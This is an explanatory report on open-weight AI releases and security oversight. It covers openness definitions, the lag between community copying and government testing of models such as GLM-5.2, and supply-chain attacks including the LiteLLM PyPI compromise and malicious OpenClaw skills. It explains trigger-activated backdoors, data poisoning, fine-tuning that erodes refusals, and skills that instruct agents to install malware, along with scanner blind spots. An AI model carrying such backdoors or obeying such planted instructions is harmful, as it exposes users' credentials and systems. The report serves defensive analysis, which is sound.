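# Open-Source AI Communities and Security Oversight

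## What are open-source AI communities, and what is formal security review?

Open-source AI communities are loose networks of companies, universities, volunteers and users who publish AI models, and the software that trains and runs them, for anyone to download, change and pass on. The practice comes from conventional software. According to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, the programmer Richard Stallman began the GNU Project in 1983 to defend people's right to modify and share programs, and the Linux operating system later showed that contributors around the world could build software that businesses would depend on. AI communities gather around websites called hubs, where people publish and download models, datasets and code. The largest is Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward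 Openness* (2026).

A formal review is a security or safety check with a defined procedure, a responsible body and a recorded result. Developers can upload a model to a hub even if it has not passed one.

### Degrees of openness

Sharing a model mainly means sharing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. In everyday speech, "open source" covers any open-weight model. In its strict sense, the term requires more than downloadable weights, but people disagree about how much more.

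The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, set out the strict meaning of open-source AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". As a compromise, the developer need not release the training data, but must describe all of it, including any that cannot be shared, explain how it was obtained, filtered and labelled, and list where others can find or buy whatever is available. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

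A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025) describes criticism of the definition from both sides. The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn was unsure whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training sets, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. Others found the definition too demanding because developers had made thousands of new versions of Meta's Llama models without seeing the training code, and none of the leading commercial releases qualified.

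The Llama argument is right about changing a model but weak about inspecting one. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, needs little beyond the weights. Finding out whether somebody planted something harmful in the original training data is harder with only the weights. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes in its post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* that people who use a model without access to its training data have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate vulnerabilities in it.

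The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, backs a more graded scheme. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "open": which parts of a model its producer has released (completeness), and whether the licences on those parts allow unrestricted use (openness). It lists 17 components and sorts them into three cumulative classes.

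| Class | What the producer must add |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, plus the test data |
| I, Open Science | A full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved at intermediate stages |

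This scheme grades how complete a release is, but a licence either passes or fails. BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration built in the open, counts only as "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses. The top class, Class I, requires the datasets themselves, which the Open Source Initiative's definition does not. A developer who carefully described a private dataset could therefore satisfy the definition and still fall short of Class I.

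Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, falls far short of either standard even though the release was generous. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes a system of 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and gives its architecture and a long table of test scores. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that the company published a technical report and parts of its own infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale. But NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own platform, lists the size of the text and image training data, the collection method and the labelling as "Undisclosed", and notes that Moonshot's model card does not identify the datasets.

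K3's licence also restricts commercial use. According to the licence text quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That clause alone conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without permission, and it would keep K3 out of even the lowest class of the Linux Foundation's scheme. Moonshot does not claim otherwise, and Willison points out that the company consistently says "open weight".

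The available fully open models are smaller. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, the largest with 32 billion parameters, released with their training data, code, intermediate weights and training logs. A researcher who sees one of these models produce an odd chain of reasoning can therefore search the training data for its origin. Few developers release this much. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, found a strong and growing supply of open weights in December 2025, but far fewer releases of data and methods.

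Someone who later builds on the model can't repair the omission either. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, count a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if every step and ingredient used to produce its weights is public, going back to commonly accepted public datasets. A volunteer who fine-tunes K3 and publishes every detail of that work would still not meet this standard, because they can't publish what Moonshot withheld.

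### Who takes part, and what each controls

Members of these communities range from AI companies to individual developers. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that grades models on openness, lists Moonshot AI and OpenAI alongside Bram Vanroy, who built Fietje on Microsoft's Phi-2, and Jon Durbin, whose Airoboros builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Individuals play a substantial part. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of model development on its hub fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, and that individual users and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads. Downloads are a crude measure, though. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and then serve it widely from its own machines.

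The companies that release weights decide the most, and they do so before release. They choose what goes into training, which safeguards to add (such as trained refusals of dangerous requests), what the licence says and whether to publish at all. After release, their control quickly weakens. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as irreversible. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but afterwards it cannot withdraw them, see who is running the model or trace misuse to a particular copy.

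A hub can scan uploaded files, put a warning on a listing or take it down, but it cannot reach copies that people have already saved. Checking the most popular models could still cover much of what people download, since about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative.

Maintainers look after the shared software used to build and run models. They decide which changes enter a project and fix its flaws, often without pay. Two such projects are PyTorch, which developers use to build and train models, and vLLM, which runs finished models efficiently. The roles overlap a good deal. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 language-model projects, describes Hugging Face as both a hub and a maker of widely used software libraries, and Meta as both a publisher of models and a contributor to PyTorch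 and vLLM. Moonshot AI also says in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it worked with maintainers and hosting firms to prepare the release and contributed code to vLLM for K3's unusual design.

The next group makes derivative models by fine-tuning a published model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Constellation Research (2026), quoting an August report by Hugging Face, reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. These people determine whether the original safeguards survive in their copies. They also determine whether later corrections reach those copies because, as Tse and colleagues observe, nobody can centrally push an update to an open-weight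 model.

Hosting firms run models on their own computers and sell access. On the day the K3 weights appeared, Willison counted seven providers offering it through one marketplace, OpenRouter. A host has controls over use that the original developer no longer has. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the operator of a remote service can identify customers, limit their usage, watch for abuse and block offenders.

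Users who run a model on their own hardware avoid all of that, and they gain privacy and a version that never changes without notice. Cost limits how many can do this. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost at least 200,000 dollars, whereas a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. For K3, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used to run such models. So fewer people can run the largest open models entirely unobserved than can download them.

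With control spread this thinly, the R Street Institute observes, there is often no single body responsible for the security of an open system.

### Insecure components and misuse

"Open-source AI is a security risk" can mean two things, and arguments about it go wrong when each person means a different one. CISA distinguishes them by whether the deployer, the person or organisation running the model, wants the harm to happen.

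Deployers who intend no harm can still suffer it if a model or the code around it is insecure. One example involves Ray, a popular open-source framework for running AI workloads across many machines. The R Street Institute describes a campaign, which became known as ShadowRay, in which attackers exploited a flaw in Ray that let them steal passwords and other credentials, take control of servers and corrupt AI models. Thousands of companies that used Ray were exposed in March 2024.

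In other cases the software works exactly as its makers intended, but the deployer uses it to harm someone else, so fixing bugs would not protect that person. Solaiman and colleagues cite deepfake applications, which put a simple interface on an image-generating model. People have used them to make sexual images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors.

The remedies differ because deployers have different interests. A company with a vulnerable server wants the repair and will install it, so CISA considers it more feasible to build protections into a model against harms the deployer does not want. CISA expects deployers who intend harm to get around many of these protections, so it also recommends measures outside the finished model, such as filtering training data, supporting victims, and writing ordinary software that resists common attacks. It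 is a separate question whether openness makes either problem worse on balance, since public inspection can also help defenders.

Some cases begin as a security flaw and lead to misuse. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's trained refusals. A firm that does this to its own customer-service assistant has an insecure component. If a customer then coaxes dangerous instructions out of the assistant, there is also misuse, by the customer rather than the firm.

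### The main kinds of formal review

Pre-release capability testing is mostly about misuse. Testers give a finished model tasks in dangerous fields, such as breaking into computers or helping with biological weapons, and compare the results with limits the developer set in advance. In a framework produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. They want the triggers set more conservatively for open-weight models, because a developer cannot count on monitoring or restricted access to catch what the tests missed.

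The developer normally decides whether to stop a release at this stage, and also has the most to gain from going ahead. Developers do sometimes stop a release. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, quotes what appears to be Meta's own assessment of one of its models, which concluded that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

In a code audit, engineers from the project or hired from outside read the source code and the other packages it relies on, looking for security flaws such as a server that accepts commands from strangers or a file loader that runs whatever instructions a downloaded file contains. They write up what they find and rank it by severity. Auditors cannot block a release, but maintainers can hold it back until they have fixed the problems, and a company can refuse to install it. The audit does not cover the model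 itself, which consists of billions of learned numbers rather than readable code, so a clean report on the software that loads a model reveals very little about how the model will behave.

Coordinated disclosure usually starts after publication, when someone discovers a flaw in software that people are already using. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, they agree on a period for preparing a fix, and then they publish the flaw and the fix together. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Ray flaw is CVE-2023-48022. Because everyone uses the same number, a hospital or a bank can check whether it runs an affected version. The number does not oblige anyone to repair the flaw, and it is assigned too late to prevent a release. The catalogue suits software, which has versions and patches, better than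 it suits a model whose refusals a user can bypass with clever wording.

Government evaluation can cover a model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, or its exposure to attack. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. CAISI can test a closed model only if the developer grants access, but it can download an open-weight model from any country. A buyer's guide by the software company Codersera (2026) draws on CAISI's evaluation of one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI reports its findings but does not license models. A bad result can discourage American agencies and companies from using a foreign model, but CAISI cannot take the weights back from people who already have them.

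## Why does open development move faster than formal review?

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai posted the weights of its language model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. CAISI then reviewed the model and published its methods and results, which makes GLM-5.2 an unusually clear case for comparing open development with formal review.

### One release and its review

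GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so open developers began by compressing it, storing each number with fewer bits at some cost in accuracy. AIToolly (2026), not the strongest source, reports that Z.ai gave day-zero access to Unsloth, the community account that specialises in such conversions, and that by 23 June Unsloth's tools could run and fine-tune the model. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, the download page for the compressed copies, offers versions from 16 bits per number down to 1. It also gives ready-made commands for about a dozen programs, several of them AI agents, so a user can start using the model by pasting in a few lines. These copies were downloaded 480,497 times in one month. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) puts downloads of the official copy at 513,000 in its first month.

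Like everyone else, CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff ran the model on rented servers and chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its customers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that their set-up wasn't distorting the results. They then tested the model on mathematics, science, software engineering, writing attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, resisting instructions hidden in emails and documents, and refusing dangerous requests. CAISI finished on 8 July and published on 17 July.

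| Days after release | Copying and use | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z.ai posts the weights | |
| 7 or earlier | Unsloth's tools run and fine-tune the model | |
| 13 | | The press reports tests by two private security companies |
| 22 | | CAISI completes its assessment |
| 30 | The official copy has about 513,000 downloads | |
| 31 | | CAISI publishes |
| 59 | Z.ai announces the next version, GLM-5.3 | |

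Open developers and CAISI both start by downloading the model, but developers can then work in parallel. One person can compress the model while another fine-tunes it and a third builds an application, and none of them needs anything from the others or from CAISI. CAISI's steps depend on one another. There is little point in testing for hijacking before the set-up reproduces known scores, and CAISI can't reach its overall findings until it has run the tests.

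Whether 31 days is late depends on the reader. According to Hugging Face, engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so most of the early enthusiasts had already moved on. Products take longer to adopt a model. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) tracks when models appear in Spaces, the applications that people host on Hugging Face, and finds that the typical delay between a model's release and its use in a new application has grown over time. A company choosing a component in the autumn could still benefit from a July report.

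### How quickly models and copies multiply

The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the hub's own mid-year report. That is roughly 2,500 more models a day over about seven months. Growth was already accelerating in 2025, when people had added more models by 27 August than in all of 2024 (AI World, 2025). Most models on the hub get little use, though, as 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads (The AI Wire, 2026).

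Counts of derivative models vary with the definition. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the August count from Hugging Face that Constellation Research quotes. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Even 113,000 is far more models than any institute could test one by one.

The time from a model's release to its first modified version is harder to estimate, because good figures exist only for individual releases. For GLM-5.2, the first modified version appeared within a week. Tencent released Hy3 on 2 July 2026, and official compressed versions followed within eleven days, according to Hugging Face. Both models are prominent, and modified versions of an obscure model may take much longer to appear or never appear.

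People also modify models that are already derivatives. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 7% of downloads on the hub go to models modified in two or more successive rounds. The model that a reviewer might have tested is at least two modifications behind the one these users download.

### Publishing without permission

Anyone with an account can upload a model, and no outside body has to approve it first. Large companies have internal checks, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly accepted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Outsiders may learn little about how a release was assessed. The paper gives the example of Meta, which released its most advanced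 open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Derivative models released sooner after their base model also get slightly more likes. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models on Hugging Face. They compared the number of likes each derivative received with how many days after the base model it appeared, holding constant the downloads of both models and the number of rival derivatives released that week. Each day of delay was associated with a fall of 0.0011 in the logarithm of likes, so a developer who spent 30 days on checks could expect about 3% fewer likes.

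The true reward for speed is probably larger, because the calculation holds downloads constant and an early release is likely to gain more of them. Even so, this is weak evidence of a frantic race. Likes measure popularity rather than quality or safety, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the study does not show that faster releases were worse. The lack of a permission step seems to matter more than the reward for releasing first.

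### Many people working in parallel

A thousand people can each make a derivative of an open model without coordinating. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps family trees among 1.86 million models, counts eighteen direct descendants of one of IBM's Granite models, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Developers could work on each of these without waiting for another to be finished.

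The original developer often does little of this work. Qwen's own team published just 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal machines, according to The AI Wire. Hugging Face reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now also search its hub, train models and publish datasets there, and have made tens of millions of requests.

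Reviewers can also work in parallel, but they gain less from it. CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular all tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate set of tests on another self-hosted copy. Having three teams test the same model makes the findings about it more reliable but doesn't reduce the number of other models waiting for review.

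### Nobody owns the whole chain

Suppose a firm builds an internal coding assistant on a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Z.ai trained the model, Unsloth compressed it, volunteers maintain the program that loads it, somebody else wrote the agent, and the firm decides which files the agent may access. A reviewer who finds a problem must first work out which of them is responsible for it.

In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat noted an "apparent absence" of processes for managing public models over their lifetime and assigning ownership. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* points out that a base model's good reputation does not automatically carry over to its derivatives. Developers can copy a model without any agreement between the parties involved, but reviewers of the finished system need information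 from nearly all of them.

### Scarce reviewers, equipment and expertise

NIST lists CAISI assessments of four open-weight models released in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The hub gained around half a million models over roughly the same period. Hardly any of those could help an attacker more than existing tools do, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it gives a sense of how selective government testing has to be.

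Computing costs are not always the obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test in which a model must break into a simulated company network over 32 steps. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt by GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 at list prices, so AISI's ten attempts would cost about $460.

Expert labour is the costly part of formal testing. Experts had to design AISI's test network, plant its weaknesses and interpret the results, and even then AISI could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Equipment matters more to volunteers. CAISI used data-centre chips that few individuals can afford, so amateurs who want to check a model of this size will mostly have to use a heavily compressed copy.

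### A fixed report on a changing object

CAISI tested the 8-bit GLM-5.2 but not the 1-bit version or any copy with the trained refusals removed, so it describes its misuse findings as a lower bound. Compression alone can change a model noticeably. Hugging Face reports that Bonsai, a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to about one bit per number, keeps around 90% of the full-size model's benchmark scores. A reviewer who tested only the full-size model would have no direct evidence of what the compressed version had lost.

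Fine-tuning is even harder to track because, as Özcan and colleagues note, standard evaluations often don't detect when it has accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The files on a hub may also change. Machines Against Humanity warns that a file that scans clean today may not be clean tomorrow if the uploader can replace it under the same name. A careful report therefore has to identify the exact version it covers, which reduces the number of copies it applies to.

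### Procedures that assume one provider

Many common AI safety measures, such as monitoring use and banning abusive customers, depend on a company standing between the model and its users. The tests reflect this too. When CAISI examined the safeguards of closed American models, it tested them with the same filters that the public encounters, so its results applied to everyone using those services. GLM-5.2 has no single public configuration, and CAISI cautions that tests run through Z.ai's own service or other hosts might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

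A reviewer could test both the bare weights and the ten most popular services built on them. This would reveal more but take perhaps ten times the work, and it still wouldn't cover people who run the model at home.

### An illustrative backlog

If a hub received 1,000 models a day and its team could examine 50 in depth, 950 would go unexamined each day, and the backlog would reach 28,500 after 30 days. (These numbers are illustrative, though Hugging Face actually grows by more than 1,000 models a day.) Doubling the team would reduce the backlog only to 27,000. To keep up, the hub would need twenty times as many reviewers.

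These models can still get some checks. Hugging Face scans repositories for malware, risky file types and exposed passwords, and software can do this for every upload. But these scans cannot show whether a model behaves safely.

One solution is to examine the most popular models first, and in one respect it works very well. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories on the real hub account for 99.2% of downloads. If the imaginary hub followed the same pattern, about 15 of each day's 1,000 uploads would eventually reach nearly all its users, and a team of this size could examine every one with time to spare. Ranking by downloads would direct reviewers to popular components, where a flaw can hurt many people who meant no harm.

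Reviewers cannot use download counts to prioritize models on the day of upload, because every model starts at zero. If they wait to see which models become popular, users will have already installed them. Ranking by total downloads also heavily favors older models. No model published in 2026 is among the hub's 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022.

Popularity is also a poor guide to misuse, because a criminal needs only one copy of a capable model. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of all-time downloads but include the models that official testers worry about most. A small model used for text search had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than 400 times GLM-5.2's monthly rate, and it is of little use for breaking into a company. Ranking models by downloads would also miss a malicious file meant for a single firm, or a flaw spread across a hundred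 little-used conversions of the same model.

AISI avoids some of this because it chooses models for their capability instead. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A sensible hub would combine both approaches by counting downloads across each family of copies and reserving some reviews for new models with unusual abilities. There would still be a backlog, but reviewers would have chosen which models to leave unreviewed.

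### Fast companies and fast volunteers

Lopez Conte (2026) argues in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an analysis for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that policy responses have yet to keep pace with innovation. Speed is not unique to open developers, since closed laboratories also move quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by early July 2026 CAISI was comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8. Sidhpurwala and colleagues criticized the AI industry as a whole, not open developers in particular, for putting speed ahead of thorough safety testing.

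Informal review can also be faster than official review. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported independent tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry thirteen days after GLM-5.2's release, more than two weeks before CAISI published its review. Once the weights were public, neither company needed Z.ai's permission to run the model.

Volunteers do something similar less formally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, records users comparing models based on their own tests, asking for new compressed versions and offering spare computing power. One user calls a model "the best 7b model I've found in my personal testing". A volunteer who spots a broken conversion can upload a corrected one the same afternoon, which is faster than any government office will act. But nobody is responsible for looking for problems.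 Members focus on models they enjoy using, and a post about which one performs best may contain nothing about whether it is secure.

Formal review can come before a model's weights are released if the developer allows time for it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the assessment covers only selected tests, and its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

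Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that outside security partners vetted by Z.ai took part. The delay set a useful precedent, but it was voluntary and eight days shorter than CAISI's assessment of the previous model.

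Open and closed development differ less in speed than in the checks before release and the control developers keep afterward. An open developer may set up a review that can block a release, but no one else can count on it, and the developer can't recall a model after publishing it. CAISI, for instance, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks. A closed provider with the same result could tighten its filters for every customer that evening. Z.ai can publish a more cautious model, but people who prefer the June version can keep using it.

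## What security flaws spread through shared models and code?

Missing refusals like those CAISI found in GLM-5.2 matter most to the people an attacker might target. The danger to someone who downloads a model in good faith is that the download itself will harm them. Besides the weights, they usually need a program to load the model and the packages that program depends on, and they may add a fine-tuning dataset or add-ons for an AI agent. An attacker can hide something harmful in any of these.

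### Model files that run code

Some model file formats store instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, common in older model files, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that opens the file carries them out. If an attacker has added an instruction to start another program, that program will run on the user's computer when the file is opened, before the model is used.

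Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which removes this danger by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no place for instructions. But some models with unusual designs require the user to run Python files published alongside the weights, and those files can do anything an ordinary program can. An attacker may also find a bug in the software that reads a safe format.

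Scanners are good at recognising known harmful files. Hugging Face uses VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, to check a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file against known threats, according to OpenClaw, an open-source agent project that also uses VirusTotal. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a new or slightly altered file passes this check. Other scanners look inside the file for suspicious commands, which attackers try to disguise. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* describes findings by the security company Acronis that attackers used Hugging Face and other sites to spread password stealers and other malware posing as AI tools.

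### Poisoned datasets and hidden behaviour

Dataset files can carry code just as model files can, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with an uploaded dataset. A dataset that is safe to open can still teach a model something its developer doesn't want. Suppose an attacker adds programs to a public collection, and those programs contain a security hole only when a comment mentions a certain company. A coding model fine-tuned on the collection may then write insecure code when a comment mentions that company.

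Researchers call such a habit a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off a trigger. An attacker can also skip the dataset and publish a model with the backdoor already trained in. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. A malware scanner won't detect it because the file contains only learned numbers, and the safetensors format stores those numbers whether or not they encode a backdoor.

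A digital signature doesn't help much here either. It shows who published the weights and that nobody has altered them since, so it can catch a swapped file, but it would be just as valid if the publisher had poisoned the model or unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Someone with access to the training data can at least search it for odd examples, which is possible with Olmo 3 but not with Kimi K3.

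It is hard to say how often this happens. The cases below all involve malicious code or instructions rather than hidden behaviour in weights. Attackers may prefer ordinary programs because using one to steal passwords takes less work than training a model to misbehave on cue. But people would also fail to notice a well-made backdoor, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety.

### How attackers compromised LiteLLM

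LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. LiteLLM used Trivy in the automated pipeline that checks its releases. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers say they believe the attackers got in this way and then uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on 24 March. The source code on GitHub was clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. The uploaded packages searched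 a machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

An engineer at FutureSearch caught the malware partly because it was badly written. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug then made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer.

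PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the LiteLLM package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at "about 40 minutes", but PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the service. The maintainers' own advice covers anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying an exact version during a period of more than five hours.

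The number of victims is less certain, because one company's build systems may download the same package many times a day. In August the security company Corgea (2026) relayed an estimate that the attack had exposed roughly 434,000 build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations. The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads unless many pipelines used a stored copy of the package, so the estimate is better treated as a rough guess at exposure than as a count of thefts.

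PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specifies fixed versions of its components. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped this attack. Because a cooldown can delay urgent repairs, PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets security updates through. A three-day cooldown also depends on someone else, such as a researcher scanning new uploads or an early user, finding the malware within those three days.

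Signing would have helped with LiteLLM. PyPI lets projects publish with short-lived credentials tied to their release pipeline, and attaches a digital attestation showing where a package came from. The malicious LiteLLM versions bypassed the pipeline, so a missing attestation could have warned users. But Trend Micro found that in a similar attack on the elementary-data package, attackers had triggered the project's own pipeline, which built and signed the malicious package. The signature was genuine and correctly identified the pipeline, but users could not tell from it that an attacker had triggered the build.

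### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's agent became very popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, which are mostly written instructions for doing a job, and share them through a public registry, ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Nobody verified the publisher's identity.

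The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills in the ClawHub registry around the start of February and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, although their share of the registry had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

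Other counts differ a good deal. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230, found between 27 January and 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported Acronis's count. Acronis traced 334 of its 575 skills to one account. That is almost exactly the size of Koi's main campaign, so the November count may largely cover the same winter attack. None of the counts includes victims, but in all of them a few accounts published most of the malicious skills.

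*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and found that 86.3% told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first, which was usually conventional malware. Unlike a malicious package, which typically acts when someone installs or loads it, a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a task. That helps disguise the attack, because a request for passwords can look like part of setting up a login.

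According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal would scan every skill on its registry, ClawHub. A language model now reads the whole package, including any scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw warned that a "clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". A skill can ask an agent in plain English to do something harmful without containing any recognisable malware.

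### How well the scanners work

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the three scanners that ClawHub uses: VirusTotal, one based on a language model, and one that looks for suspicious patterns in the files. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed about 23,702 of them. Only 446 skills were flagged by all three.

To find out which scanner was right, two security specialists read 180 skills without seeing the scan results and decided which ones needed human review. The language-model scanner caught about 61% of the skills that the specialists flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the specialists would have flagged about 24%. These percentages describe a small pool of 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The specialists also flagged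 skills because they needed a closer look, which takes much less evidence than proving malice.

The scanners disagree partly because they detect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that SkillSpector, a scanner based on a language model, flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry rated suspicious but only 6.8% of those it rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector seems better at detecting risky instructions, and VirusTotal at detecting malware. A majority vote would discard most flags, since 81.9% of them came from only one scanner.

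Users can't easily fill the gap themselves. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars or comments. Looking for sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network, doesn't narrow the search much either, because 85% of the readable skills mentioned at least one and agents would be much less useful without them.

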